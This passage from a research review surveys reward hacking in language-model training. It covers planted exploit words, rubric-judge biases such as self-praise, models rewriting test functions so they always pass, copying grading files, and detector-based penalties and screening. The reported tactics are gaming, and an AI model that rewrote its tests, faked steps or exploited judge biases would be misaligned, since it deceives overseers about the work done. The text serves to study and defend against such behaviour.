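Other training setups can amplify much rarer behaviour. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect planted an arbitrary exploit by secretly rewarding a one-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% after 100 steps, when it was still becoming more common.

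With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2, far below the threshold of 1.92. But the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 100 times as high as in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, and the hidden reward detected the word every time it appeared. A threshold measured in one setup may therefore be much too high for another.

Prime Intellect also found that the model picked up the hidden word faster when the task was too easy or too hard than when the model could keep improving at it. In a second set of experiments, the model had to follow writing rules such as avoiding commas, and the hidden word was "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any reward for the task, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of its answers in 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, the model satisfied it from the start, and "silver" took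 47 steps to reach half. When the reward was an average over seven rules, the model could keep improving, and "silver" took 77 steps.

The two rewards work differently, so the result for easy tasks doesn't necessarily conflict with the maths experiments, where exploitation never occurred on easy problems. A fake maths answer replaces an honest one and can earn no more than a correct answer, whereas the hidden word earns a bonus on top of the task reward. When every answer already follows the rules, the bonus is the only difference left for training to reinforce.

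In one of these experiments, the company added a rule against using the letter "v", which encouraged the model to use "silver" when it should have discouraged it. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the model found it harder to raise its honest score, and the hidden bonus became the easier way to improve. The rule worked against the exploit but left the hidden reward for "silver" in place. Still, the experiment shows how a fix can backfire by making honest work less rewarding. The company reports only one onset for each setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs varied.

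The order of the training problems also matters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems and measured when at least half of a policy's attempts were hacks. Policies that hacked more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. Producing more attempts per problem could make policies reach it sooner, probably because they were more likely to find a rare exploit. Starting with easy problems could have the same effect, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped later in training, when there were few honest solutions to compete with the hacks.

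Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct, hacked and other answers to each problem. They fitted it to runs of a small model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a larger one, with a typical error of 11%. They also used the simulator to help choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. A developer who blocks one exploit could use the same approach to delay the next one, although they did not test this. Each of their environments had a single designed loophole, so the simulator predicts when hacking will dominate but not which exploit will replace another.

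### Finding a bias and making use of it

Judges of essays or medical advice have subtler biases than a preference for "{". They may favour flattery, certain phrases or answers that praise themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL to study how a policy comes to exploit such biases, which they describe in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checks for one chosen feature, and the reward includes a bonus of 0.5 if that feature is present. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the policy starts producing worse answers to get the bonus.

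One paper distinguishes a bias's discoverability, or how soon the policy begins to exploit it, from its exploitability, or how quickly exploitation then grows. In its experiments, a model with four billion parameters was trained on two kinds of task with four biases, one bias per run. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
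| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Health questions | A warm closing tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each task, the policy started exploiting a feature later when its ratio was lower. This is probably because rewarding a good answer that happens to end warmly also reinforces the warm ending. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so it was reinforced less in this way. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a feature was overall.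 Wang and colleagues suspect that the two biases the policy never exploited were too rare.

How readily the model exploited a bias depended on how easily it could produce the rewarded feature. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model succeeded at least 95% of the time with certain words, a warm tone or self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the fixed format. The format was also the only feature whose use grew slowly after the model began exploiting it. A larger bonus made this exploit start earlier, but the format still took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

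The distinction suggests that blocking one exploit could lead to another after a delay. If a judge favoured both a warm tone and self-praise, correcting the bias towards warmth might appear to end the gaming for hundreds of steps before self-praise became common. Self-praise might then spread quickly, because it is easy for the model to write. This too is untested, since each CHERRL run contained only one deliberate bias and the researchers did not remove it.

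### Retreat and return

A policy may stop using one exploit, solve tasks legitimately for a while and then adopt another exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports this in two small models that could overwrite the function that tested their programs. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more if the tests passed. No one told the models to change the tests.

In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, which their own programs then failed. These attempts earned little reward, and for about the next 15 steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, because the problems were of medium and high difficulty. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements so that the tests always passed. This approach soon dominated training. Both models went through the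 same three phases in all five random seeds.

The first approach failed because the models could not pass their own tests, not because anyone blocked it. The sequence still resembles displacement after a block, since one tactic lost its reward and another replaced it. Researchers who stopped at step 20 might have concluded that the models had learned to work honestly.

Two further experiments suggest that the models returned to hacking because honest reward was scarce. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did go back. The researchers then reduced the honest reward without making the problems harder, by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests.

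The proposed remedy reduces the reward for attempts in which the model's internal activations resemble those linked to taking shortcuts. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects that differed in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut, then averaged the differences in the model's activations to obtain a "shortcut direction". During training, they measured how strongly the activations for each attempt pointed in that direction and cut the reward for attempts that scored above their group's average.

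The table compares this method with others for Phi-4-mini. The hacking rate comes from tests where the model could still change the test function, and the solution rate from tests where it could not.

| Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Suppressing the shortcut direction as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
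| Reduced reward for shortcut-like attempts | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The size of the cut mattered a great deal. At half the strength used for the table, the hacking rate was still 84%. The formula suggests this is because a shortcut-like attempt keeps up to half its reward at the lower strength, so a successful hack may still earn more than an honest failure. At the higher strength, its reward becomes negative. But attempts with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward even if they are hacks, which may be one reason about a quarter of attempts still rewrote the tests.

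Removing access during training worked best on both measures, and the researchers acknowledge that restricting permissions is usually simpler than altering rewards through a model's activations. Their method is more relevant to exploits that developers cannot easily block. The experiment tracked only one kind of hack, rewriting the test function, so it does not show whether the method also prevents a move to different exploits.

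## Repairing tests, verifiers and rules

In the early 1980s, the organisers of a wargame tournament changed their rules to close loopholes that a computer program had helped to find. In the game, Traveller, players design fleets of ships within a budget of one trillion credits and send them into battle. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used his program Eurisko to design a fleet by simulating some 10,000 battles and keeping the ideas that worked. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that this fleet easily won the 1981 championship. Most players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

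The fleet also used some rules in ways the organisers had not foreseen. Every fleet had to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the fighting as fuel tenders (Lenat, 1983, *Nature of Heuristics II*). Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. For 1982 the organisers slowed such swaps and banned a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile to hit.

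According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. Under these rules, a fleet benefited if a damaged ship sank itself, because the damaged ship would otherwise make the whole fleet less agile. Eurisko won again, although the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the event. They then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

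A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the post with Armstrong's vase-breaking robot, cites the tournament as a real case of an AI finding a nearby strategy after a patch. But the search was partly human. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%.

Something similar happened in digital evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies, varies and selects simulated organisms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to breed creatures that jump. The researcher first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. The researcher then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced tall, thin creatures that fell head first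 and somersaulted, swinging that block into the air without jumping. Digital evolution differs from reinforcement learning, but both favour whatever scores well in much the same way.

Such stories show that a fix can lead to a new exploit, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Few people would submit a story about a fix that simply worked. Ten stories of failed fixes could come from 20 fixes or from 20,000, so the failure rate could be 50% or 0.05%. The stories also lack controls. For example, no one held a second 1982 tournament under the 1981 rules to see which new loopholes Eurisko would have found anyway.

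### Repairs without further training

To measure a rate, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without a repair. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) did this with 13 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models worked with files and programs on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up a program or rebuilding missing records.

One task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this properly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of grading data that already contained the identifiers, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

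In the original setup, as in many public benchmarks, the model can read grading scripts and other revealing files. Thaman tried four repairs, first separately and then together.

| Repair | What it does | Attempts with an exploit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Randomised outputs | Changes file names, or adds a random code that must carry through every step | 5.2% | 20% |
| Step verification | Checks that the model really carried out each step | 4.4% | 32% |
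| Reduced file access | Leaves only the necessary files in the task folder | 4.1% | 37% |
| Hardened boundaries | Runs the grader outside the workspace, protects its files and rejects malformed output | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | | 0.8% | 88% |

Task success barely changed, from 83.2% without the repairs to 82.8% with all four. An attempt can count as both a success and an exploit, as when o3 copied the correct identifiers. The models therefore seem to have done the work properly in most cases where the repairs removed a shortcut.

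These rates allow little displacement among the exploits that Thaman could detect. In the worst case, the repairs stopped all the original exploits, which occurred in 6.5% of attempts, and the 0.8% of attempts that still contained exploits were all cases where models had switched to new ones. Models would then have replaced about 12% of the original exploits (0.8 divided by 6.5).

The separate results also show no sign of strong displacement. The reductions from the four repairs applied separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the four together achieved 5.7. If models simply switched to whatever route was still open, each repair would achieve little alone, and the combined reduction would be larger than the sum. It was probably smaller because some repairs stop the same exploits. For example, a forged intermediate file might lack the random code and also fail the step check. Enough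 overlap of this kind could hide a moderate amount of displacement, so the comparison rules out only the extreme case.

Thaman reports the types of exploit only for all runs pooled together, so the results don't show whether the mix changed after the repairs. The most common type, at 31% of exploits, was sequence manipulation, in which a model skips a required step and fakes its result. The text puts leaked information second, at 24%, but a figure caption puts tampering second, at 19%. The overall rates also call for some caution, because the 13 models' individual rates average about 4.6% rather than 6.5%, which suggests that the two results pool the attempts differently.

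Some exploits may also have escaped detection. Fixed rules classified each attempt from a log of commands and file changes. Thaman checked 50 attempts that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but with a sample that small, as many as 6% of unflagged attempts could still contain one. The rules would be most likely to miss an unfamiliar exploit that became common only after the repairs.

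The more basic limit is that this test used models whose training was finished, and training can greatly change how readily a model exploits the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but only R1-Zero learned mainly through reinforcement learning after pretraining. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because everything after pretraining differed between the two models. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless graders improve along with the models.

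A repair that makes honest work harder could also lead models to use the remaining exploits more. Thaman gave the models harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more misleading files, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest attempts took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. All 13 models used exploits more often. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. The four repairs evidently did not have this effect on balance, since success held steady and exploits fell.

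### A stronger verifier during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared weak and strong verifiers as models continued to train. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a language model decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that this verifier credited.

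The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Each graded one training run on medicine and one on science, with all other settings the same. A panel of three more capable models then checked the credits, without affecting the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit and calculated how many of these credits were wrong, weighted by importance.

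Under the weak verifier, the wrong share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

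Overall, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. The gap was smaller on the original model's answers, before training, when the weak verifier wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria and between three and four times as many science criteria. Training therefore seems to have widened the gap, although the comparison before training used a looser standard, counting a credit as wrong if a majority of the panel rejected it.

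Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits, then grouped the explanations to see how the verifiers went wrong.

| Type of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partial match | The criterion asks for a drug's dose and its side effects, and the answer gives only the dose | 36.0% |
| Implied content | The answer never makes the required point, but the verifier infers it | 34.6% |
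| Imprecise match | The answer covers the right topic but not the specific claim | 29.4% |

The mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers and in both subjects, and it barely changed during training, which counts against a shift from one type of error to another. If the weak verifier gave 700 wrong credits, about 250 would be partial matches, 240 implied content and 210 imprecise matches. If the strong verifier gave 100, the numbers would be about 36, 35 and 29. All three types fell by roughly the same factor.

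The stronger verifier, however, judged all three types of error more accurately, so it was harder to fool on every type. The result does not show what would happen if developers fixed only partial matches. The types are also broad enough that a policy could change tactics without changing the type of error, for example by finding a new way to imply a point without stating it. Mahmoud and colleagues used only one random seed for each training setup, so they could not measure how much the mix of error types varies between repeated runs.

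### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect verifier can only check what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to those of the model trained on medicine using the strong verifier. The three panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

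The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This may be because criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that forbid something, or that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the economists' prediction that effort moves to whatever the reward measures. The evidence is a correlation, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave the question of whether adding more negative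 criteria would help to later work.

The stronger verifier reduced wrong credits and also reduced the loss of quality outside the rubric. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. This looks more like diffusion than displacement, in which the policy would give up on fooling the verifier and pad its answers instead. The remaining loss shows that the repair was incomplete.

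### A new patch after every loophole

Patching rules one loophole at a time gave a much less encouraging result in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems by Liu and colleagues. Most runs lasted 10 rounds. The table shows the five runs that they extended to 100.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Strategies that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
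| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |

The total number of loopholes found kept rising, but a running total can never fall, so it doesn't show whether loopholes became a larger or smaller share of the model's proposals. In four of the five runs, no strategy passed in the last round. By then, the patches may have closed nearly every loophole the model could think of, or they may have become so broad that they also blocked legitimate plans. Later loopholes also tended to score lower than early ones. If the score roughly reflects harm, this would be benign displacement.

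The reward partly explains the persistence. A strategy that broke a patch earned nothing. A permitted strategy earned between 0 and 1 according to its rank in its group, plus 1 if it beat the best score so far or 0.5 if it did not. Ordinary training has no such bonus for novelty, so the results probably overstate how hard a typical policy would search for new exploits.

But the bonus cannot be the whole explanation. Under the airline rules, the model set its best score at the start, so no later strategy could earn the bonus. It still went on to find dozens of loopholes. Some of the pressure to find new loopholes must have come from the patches, because a policy that kept using an old one earned nothing. Developers who block exploits one at a time create the same pressure.

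A language model wrote the patches, and many of them also banned the visible form of a strategy without changing what made it work. The model using the strategy could then keep the mechanism and change how it was described, as it did with drug patents and credit cards.

In real drug patent law, measures against individual delaying tactics have left the mechanism in place, because delaying competitors remains profitable. In the United States, a drug company could use patent lawsuits to hold up a cheaper generic version for 30 months, and could do so more than once. In 2003 Congress limited it to one such delay for each generic application. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that paying generic makers to wait could be challenged under competition law. Bills against a third tactic, moving patients to a slightly altered product before the generic arrives, had not passed by 2026. The simulated model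 prompted patches in roughly the same order.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether heavier penalties would help. Each set of rules awards points for good outcomes and deducts them for bad ones. In the social media rules, for example, 1,000 views earn 1 point, removed content loses 10 and a suspended account loses 100. The researchers multiplied only the deductions, by factors from 0 to 20, in all 32 environments based on real regulations. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model eventually found roughly the same share of known loopholes, including most of them at 20 times the normal penalty.

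Two features of the design make this less surprising. The penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, rather than to the use of a loophole, so a loophole that avoided those outcomes incurred no extra penalty, however large the penalties were. The reward also depended on how strategies ranked against one another, so a larger penalty mattered only if it changed their order. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about penalties for using a loophole.

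General limits on training did little better. Without these limits, the model rediscovered an average of 70% of the known loopholes across three sets of rules. Making its outputs less random lowered this to 57%, the best result of any method tested. Keeping the model close to its starting point made almost no difference.

### Simulated firms and a check on harm

A simulation of businesses suggests that a repair can cause some displacement and still be worth making. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) models markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which of seven strategies earns the most. The strategies range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it, and several are what the paper calls edge strategies, such as staying just inside a legal limit or using a loophole. The firms are simple learning programs rather than language models, and the costs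 and harms are the author's assumptions, not estimates from real markets.

The paper compares fixed, precise rules with an "anti-gaming" design that has the same expected number of audits. This design makes audits less predictable and adds an outcome check, which triggers a review at signs of harm to consumers, even if the firm has stayed within the legal limit. The table gives averages over the last part of 30 simulation runs.

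| | Fixed rules | Anti-gaming design |
|---|---|---|
| All edge strategies | 86.8% | 80.2% |
| Loophole use | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| Harm to consumers (index) | 0.202 | 0.177 |

If loophole use counts as an edge strategy, as the paper implies, the other edge strategies fell by 7.8 points while loophole use rose by 1.2, so the displacement share is about 15%. Under the model's assumptions, using a loophole does more harm than staying close to the limit, so the shift was partly towards a more harmful strategy. Total harm still fell by about an eighth. The rise in loophole use may be due to chance, since the paper's significance tests cover total edge strategies and harm but not loophole use alone.

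The outcome check reduced harm more than any other part of the design. In a smaller set of 12 runs, removing it raised the harm index from 0.177 to 0.197, whereas removing the unpredictable audits raised it only to 0.179. Removing the check also lowered loophole use from 12.8% to 11.9%, so the check may also have caused the small shift towards loopholes.

Updating the rules alone achieved much less. When the regulator moved the legal limit and adjusted the number of audits in response to harm or to firms crowding near the limit, the harm index fell only from 0.202 to 0.194. Firms stayed about as close to the limit as before because they could learn where the new one was. The outcome check was harder to evade because finding the limit was not enough to get around it.

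### Narrow and broad repairs

The difference between changing the mechanism and changing only the wording also matters in the sudoku example. Suppose the developers reject any program that contains the five stored answers as plain text. The model can still pass by encoding the answers or storing them as differences from another grid. If the test instead draws new puzzles on every run, stored answers won't work in any form.

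The developers face the same choice when the model edits the test file. They could forbid the particular edit they saw, or run a clean copy of the tests where the model cannot reach it. A clean copy, together with new puzzles, blocks most ways to pass the tests without writing a working solver.

The experiments fit this distinction fairly well once the two kinds of test are separated.

| | Narrow repair | Broad repair |
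|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Each of Thaman's repairs alone cut exploits by 20% to 42% | All four together cut them by 88% |
| Continued training | After researchers masked the winning pattern in the maths experiments, another took over within 20 steps of the original onset; SocioHack's model kept finding loopholes | A stronger verifier reduced every type of wrong credit, but quality outside the rubric still fell |

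The clearest cases of displacement come from narrow repairs followed by continued training. This is expected, because similar exploits remain and training has time to reinforce them. By contrast, the policy trained with the stronger verifier did not shift from one type of error to another, even though it trained for just as long. This suggests that the breadth of a repair matters even when training continues.

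The comparison is loose, though, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of an exploit, and the maths experiments had planted substitute exploits that a normal policy might lack. For a cleaner test, researchers could use Thaman's tasks to train copies of one policy with no repair, with each repair alone and with all four, then count every type of exploit in each run. If narrow repairs are the problem, untargeted exploits should rise in the runs with a single repair and stay low in the runs with all four.

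Broad repairs have drawbacks. GPT-OSS-120B is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason developers still train with weak verifiers. A broad rule can also reject honest work, which leaves training with less honest behaviour to reinforce. The last rounds of SocioHack may illustrate this. An outcome check avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a list of forbidden methods, but it works only if the developers can observe the harm. In the simulated markets, the outcome check's advantage was greatest when harmful conduct was easy to see.

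## Penalizing detected exploits during training

Developers can stop rewarding an exploit without repairing the task that allows it. They run a detector on every answer during training, then either subtract reward from the flagged answers (a penalty) or drop them from the update (screening). Because the exploit is still possible, the result depends on how many hacks the detector misses and how many legitimate answers it flags by mistake.

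### How penalties and screening change the update

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard coding problem. One is a real solution, three are hacks that pass the tests, and four are honest attempts that fail. The grader gives the real solution and the hacks a reward of 1 and the failed attempts a reward of 0. The table shows the advantage GRPO would calculate for each answer if the detector flagged exactly the three hacks.

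| Answer | No intervention | Screening | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Each hack | 1.00 | None | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| Each honest failure | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.38 | 0.38 |

With no intervention, training strengthens a hack as much as a real solution. Screening removes hacks before GRPO calculates the average reward, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them directly. A penalty of 1 gives a hack the same reward as an honest failure, and training makes both slightly less likely. A penalty of 2 gives a hack a lower reward than an honest failure.

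Now suppose the detector misses one of the three hacks.

| Answer | Screening | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Missed hack | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Each flagged hack | None | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Each honest failure | −0.71 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| Sum over the three hacks | 1.41 | 0.58 | −1.41 |

The missed hack gets a larger advantage than the 1.00 it would have had without a detector, because the flagged hacks no longer raise the group's average. If all three hacks use the same exploit, a penalty of 2 still discourages it overall, while screening and a penalty of 1 do not. But a penalty could cause displacement if the missed hack uses a different exploit. For example, if the two flagged answers hardcode the expected outputs and the third edits the test file, a detector built only for hardcoding makes training reinforce editing the test file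 more strongly.

If the detector falsely flags the real solution along with the three hacks, screening leaves four failures with equal rewards, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A penalty of 1 has the same result, since all eight answers then score 0. A penalty of 2 gives the real solution an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely. Larger penalties make up for more missed hacks, but they also make false alarms more harmful.

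### Detectors of different quality

Experiments on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, compared the two methods directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 200 steps on medium and hard problems. The function "run_tests" checked each program, but a program could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt gave the function's name but didn't mention this flaw. An answer counted as a hack if it failed the real tests but passed its own version of "run_tests".

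Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. With no intervention, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained model hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

The researchers then repeated the training with penalties or screening, using three random seeds for each combination of method and detector. One detector was an exact check against the real tests, another was a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations), and a third was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

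| Detector | Answers classified correctly in training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacking | Hacking took over one of three runs |
| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Hacking took over two of three runs |

They also deliberately made the exact check less accurate by flipping some of its labels. With 90% of the labels correct, hacking still took over one of the three runs despite the penalty, for an average hacking rate of 15%. The probe did better even though it was less accurate. Accuracy is a poor guide here partly because it combines misses with false alarms. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. The researchers suggest that the probe may have reacted to early signs of hacking. With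 three runs per setup, the probe's better result could also be due to luck.

The penalty failed with the 90% detector because it was too small. A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3. A flagged hack therefore kept 0.5, the same as a correctly formatted failure, while a missed hack kept the full 3.5. On average a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.8, which was more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A penalty above about 3.33 would have removed this advantage, and a detector that caught only 70% of hacks would need a penalty above about 4.29. The researchers propose a penalty of 4 but did not test it.

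Screening failed in another way in one run. The probe discarded more and more answers, until it was removing over half of each batch. Real solutions were rare, so the few hacks it missed made up a large share of the remaining rewarded answers, and hacking spread within a few steps.

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%. Across all five detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 runs with screening and one of the 15 with penalties. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. The results slightly favour penalties, but training a single model with each method could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

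Poor detectors also hurt the model's coding. The correlation between a detector's accuracy and the share of problems the model solved after training was 0.83 with screening and 0.75 with penalties. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, which is consistent with the example with false alarms. With the exact check, models trained with either method solved more problems than a model trained with the loophole closed. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it.

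The hacking that remained was the targeted exploit. Apart from the replaceable function, the reward depended on the full set of tests, so the policy had few other ways to game it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether blocking one exploit pushes a model into a different one. The models disabled the tests in several ways, such as printing results instead of checking them or checking only the easiest cases, so the experiment could have shown a shift between variants of the same exploit. But the researchers report these variants only for training without an intervention.

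Penalizing the hacks did seem to hold back one related behaviour that the detector did not target, which would be diffusion on a small scale. The exact check did not flag answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Under screening, these answers became more common, and actual hacks gradually increased with them, even though no hack ever contributed to an update. Under penalties, there was little or no such rise.

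The hacking rates in these experiments come from the real tests, not from the detector that supplied the penalty. This matters because penalizing detected misbehaviour has sometimes made the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

### Penalties, filtered data and inoculation

*Countdown-Code* tested penalties on a model that had already seen examples of hacking. In each arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the program that checks the answer, so instead of solving the puzzle, it can change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the checker. A hidden true score compares the answer with the original puzzle.

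The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the checker, including the about 1.2% that passed by tampering. Reinforcement learning then brought the model's hacking rate to 96%. Without the fine-tuning, the model had not learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

In a test of penalties, correct answers earned 1, failures 0 and successful hacks 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The true score recovered and kept improving. This is surprising at first, because even with the largest penalty a hack earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. In the LeetCode experiments, that reward would have encouraged more hacking.

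The difference is probably that the model could learn to solve these puzzles. Training weakens a hack whenever the group's average reward is higher than the hack's own. Suppose *p* is 0.5. If a group contains five correct answers, one hack and two failures, the average is 0.69 and the hack's 0.5 is below it. If the group contains one correct answer, one hack and six failures, the average is 0.19 and training strengthens the hack. Whether a partial penalty works can therefore depend on whether the policy can do the task. The detector also matters. Every hack in this environment changes a file, so a simple comparison with the original files can catch it.

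Removing the examples of tampering (fewer than 200) before fine-tuning worked even better. When the researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning with no penalty, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true score reached about 0.78, the highest of any method. The files were as easy to change as before, but the policy rarely tried to change them, so training had almost no hacks to reinforce. In the terms used for the maths experiments, the filter reduced propensity but did not change the false-positive rate. Filtering requires an exact check of every example, but only once.

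The third method, inoculation prompting, instructs the model during training to use the exploit, so that the model may come to associate hacking with that instruction. The model hacked nearly every time with the instruction, but almost never once the researchers removed it for testing. The true score fell early in training and only partly recovered. Inoculation was less reliable in the LeetCode experiments, where some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost complete hacking. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

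*Countdown-Code* does not break down the hacks that remained under the penalties by type, so it is unclear whether the model switched exploits. Without a penalty, this model hacked almost entirely by rewriting the checker. A smaller model that learned to hack without the fine-tuning always changed the target instead. The penalty applied to both exploits, and total hacking was far lower with it.

The penalty also reduced hacking on HumanEval and LeetCode, two sets of ordinary programming problems, which is better evidence about other exploits. The penalty had applied to altering files, but on these problems the monitor looked for programs that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values. It is therefore less likely that the model merely carried over its avoidance of the penalized exploit, and the reduction counts as diffusion.

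The diffusion was incomplete. On HumanEval, the largest penalty cut the rate from 38% to 15%, but the original model's rate was only 3%, so the penalty prevented about two-thirds of the increase. These rates are shares of the programs that passed the visible tests, so they could also fall if honest solutions became more common. But to explain the whole drop, honest solutions would have had to become about 3.5 times as common relative to hacks. The result covers one model, and the monitor, a small language model, had only moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers.

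### Hacking rates across successive models

Developers of large models combine many penalties, repairs and other changes, and some publish how often each new model hacks. They usually do this in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests. Readers can follow several measures of hacking across about 18 months of Anthropic's cards.

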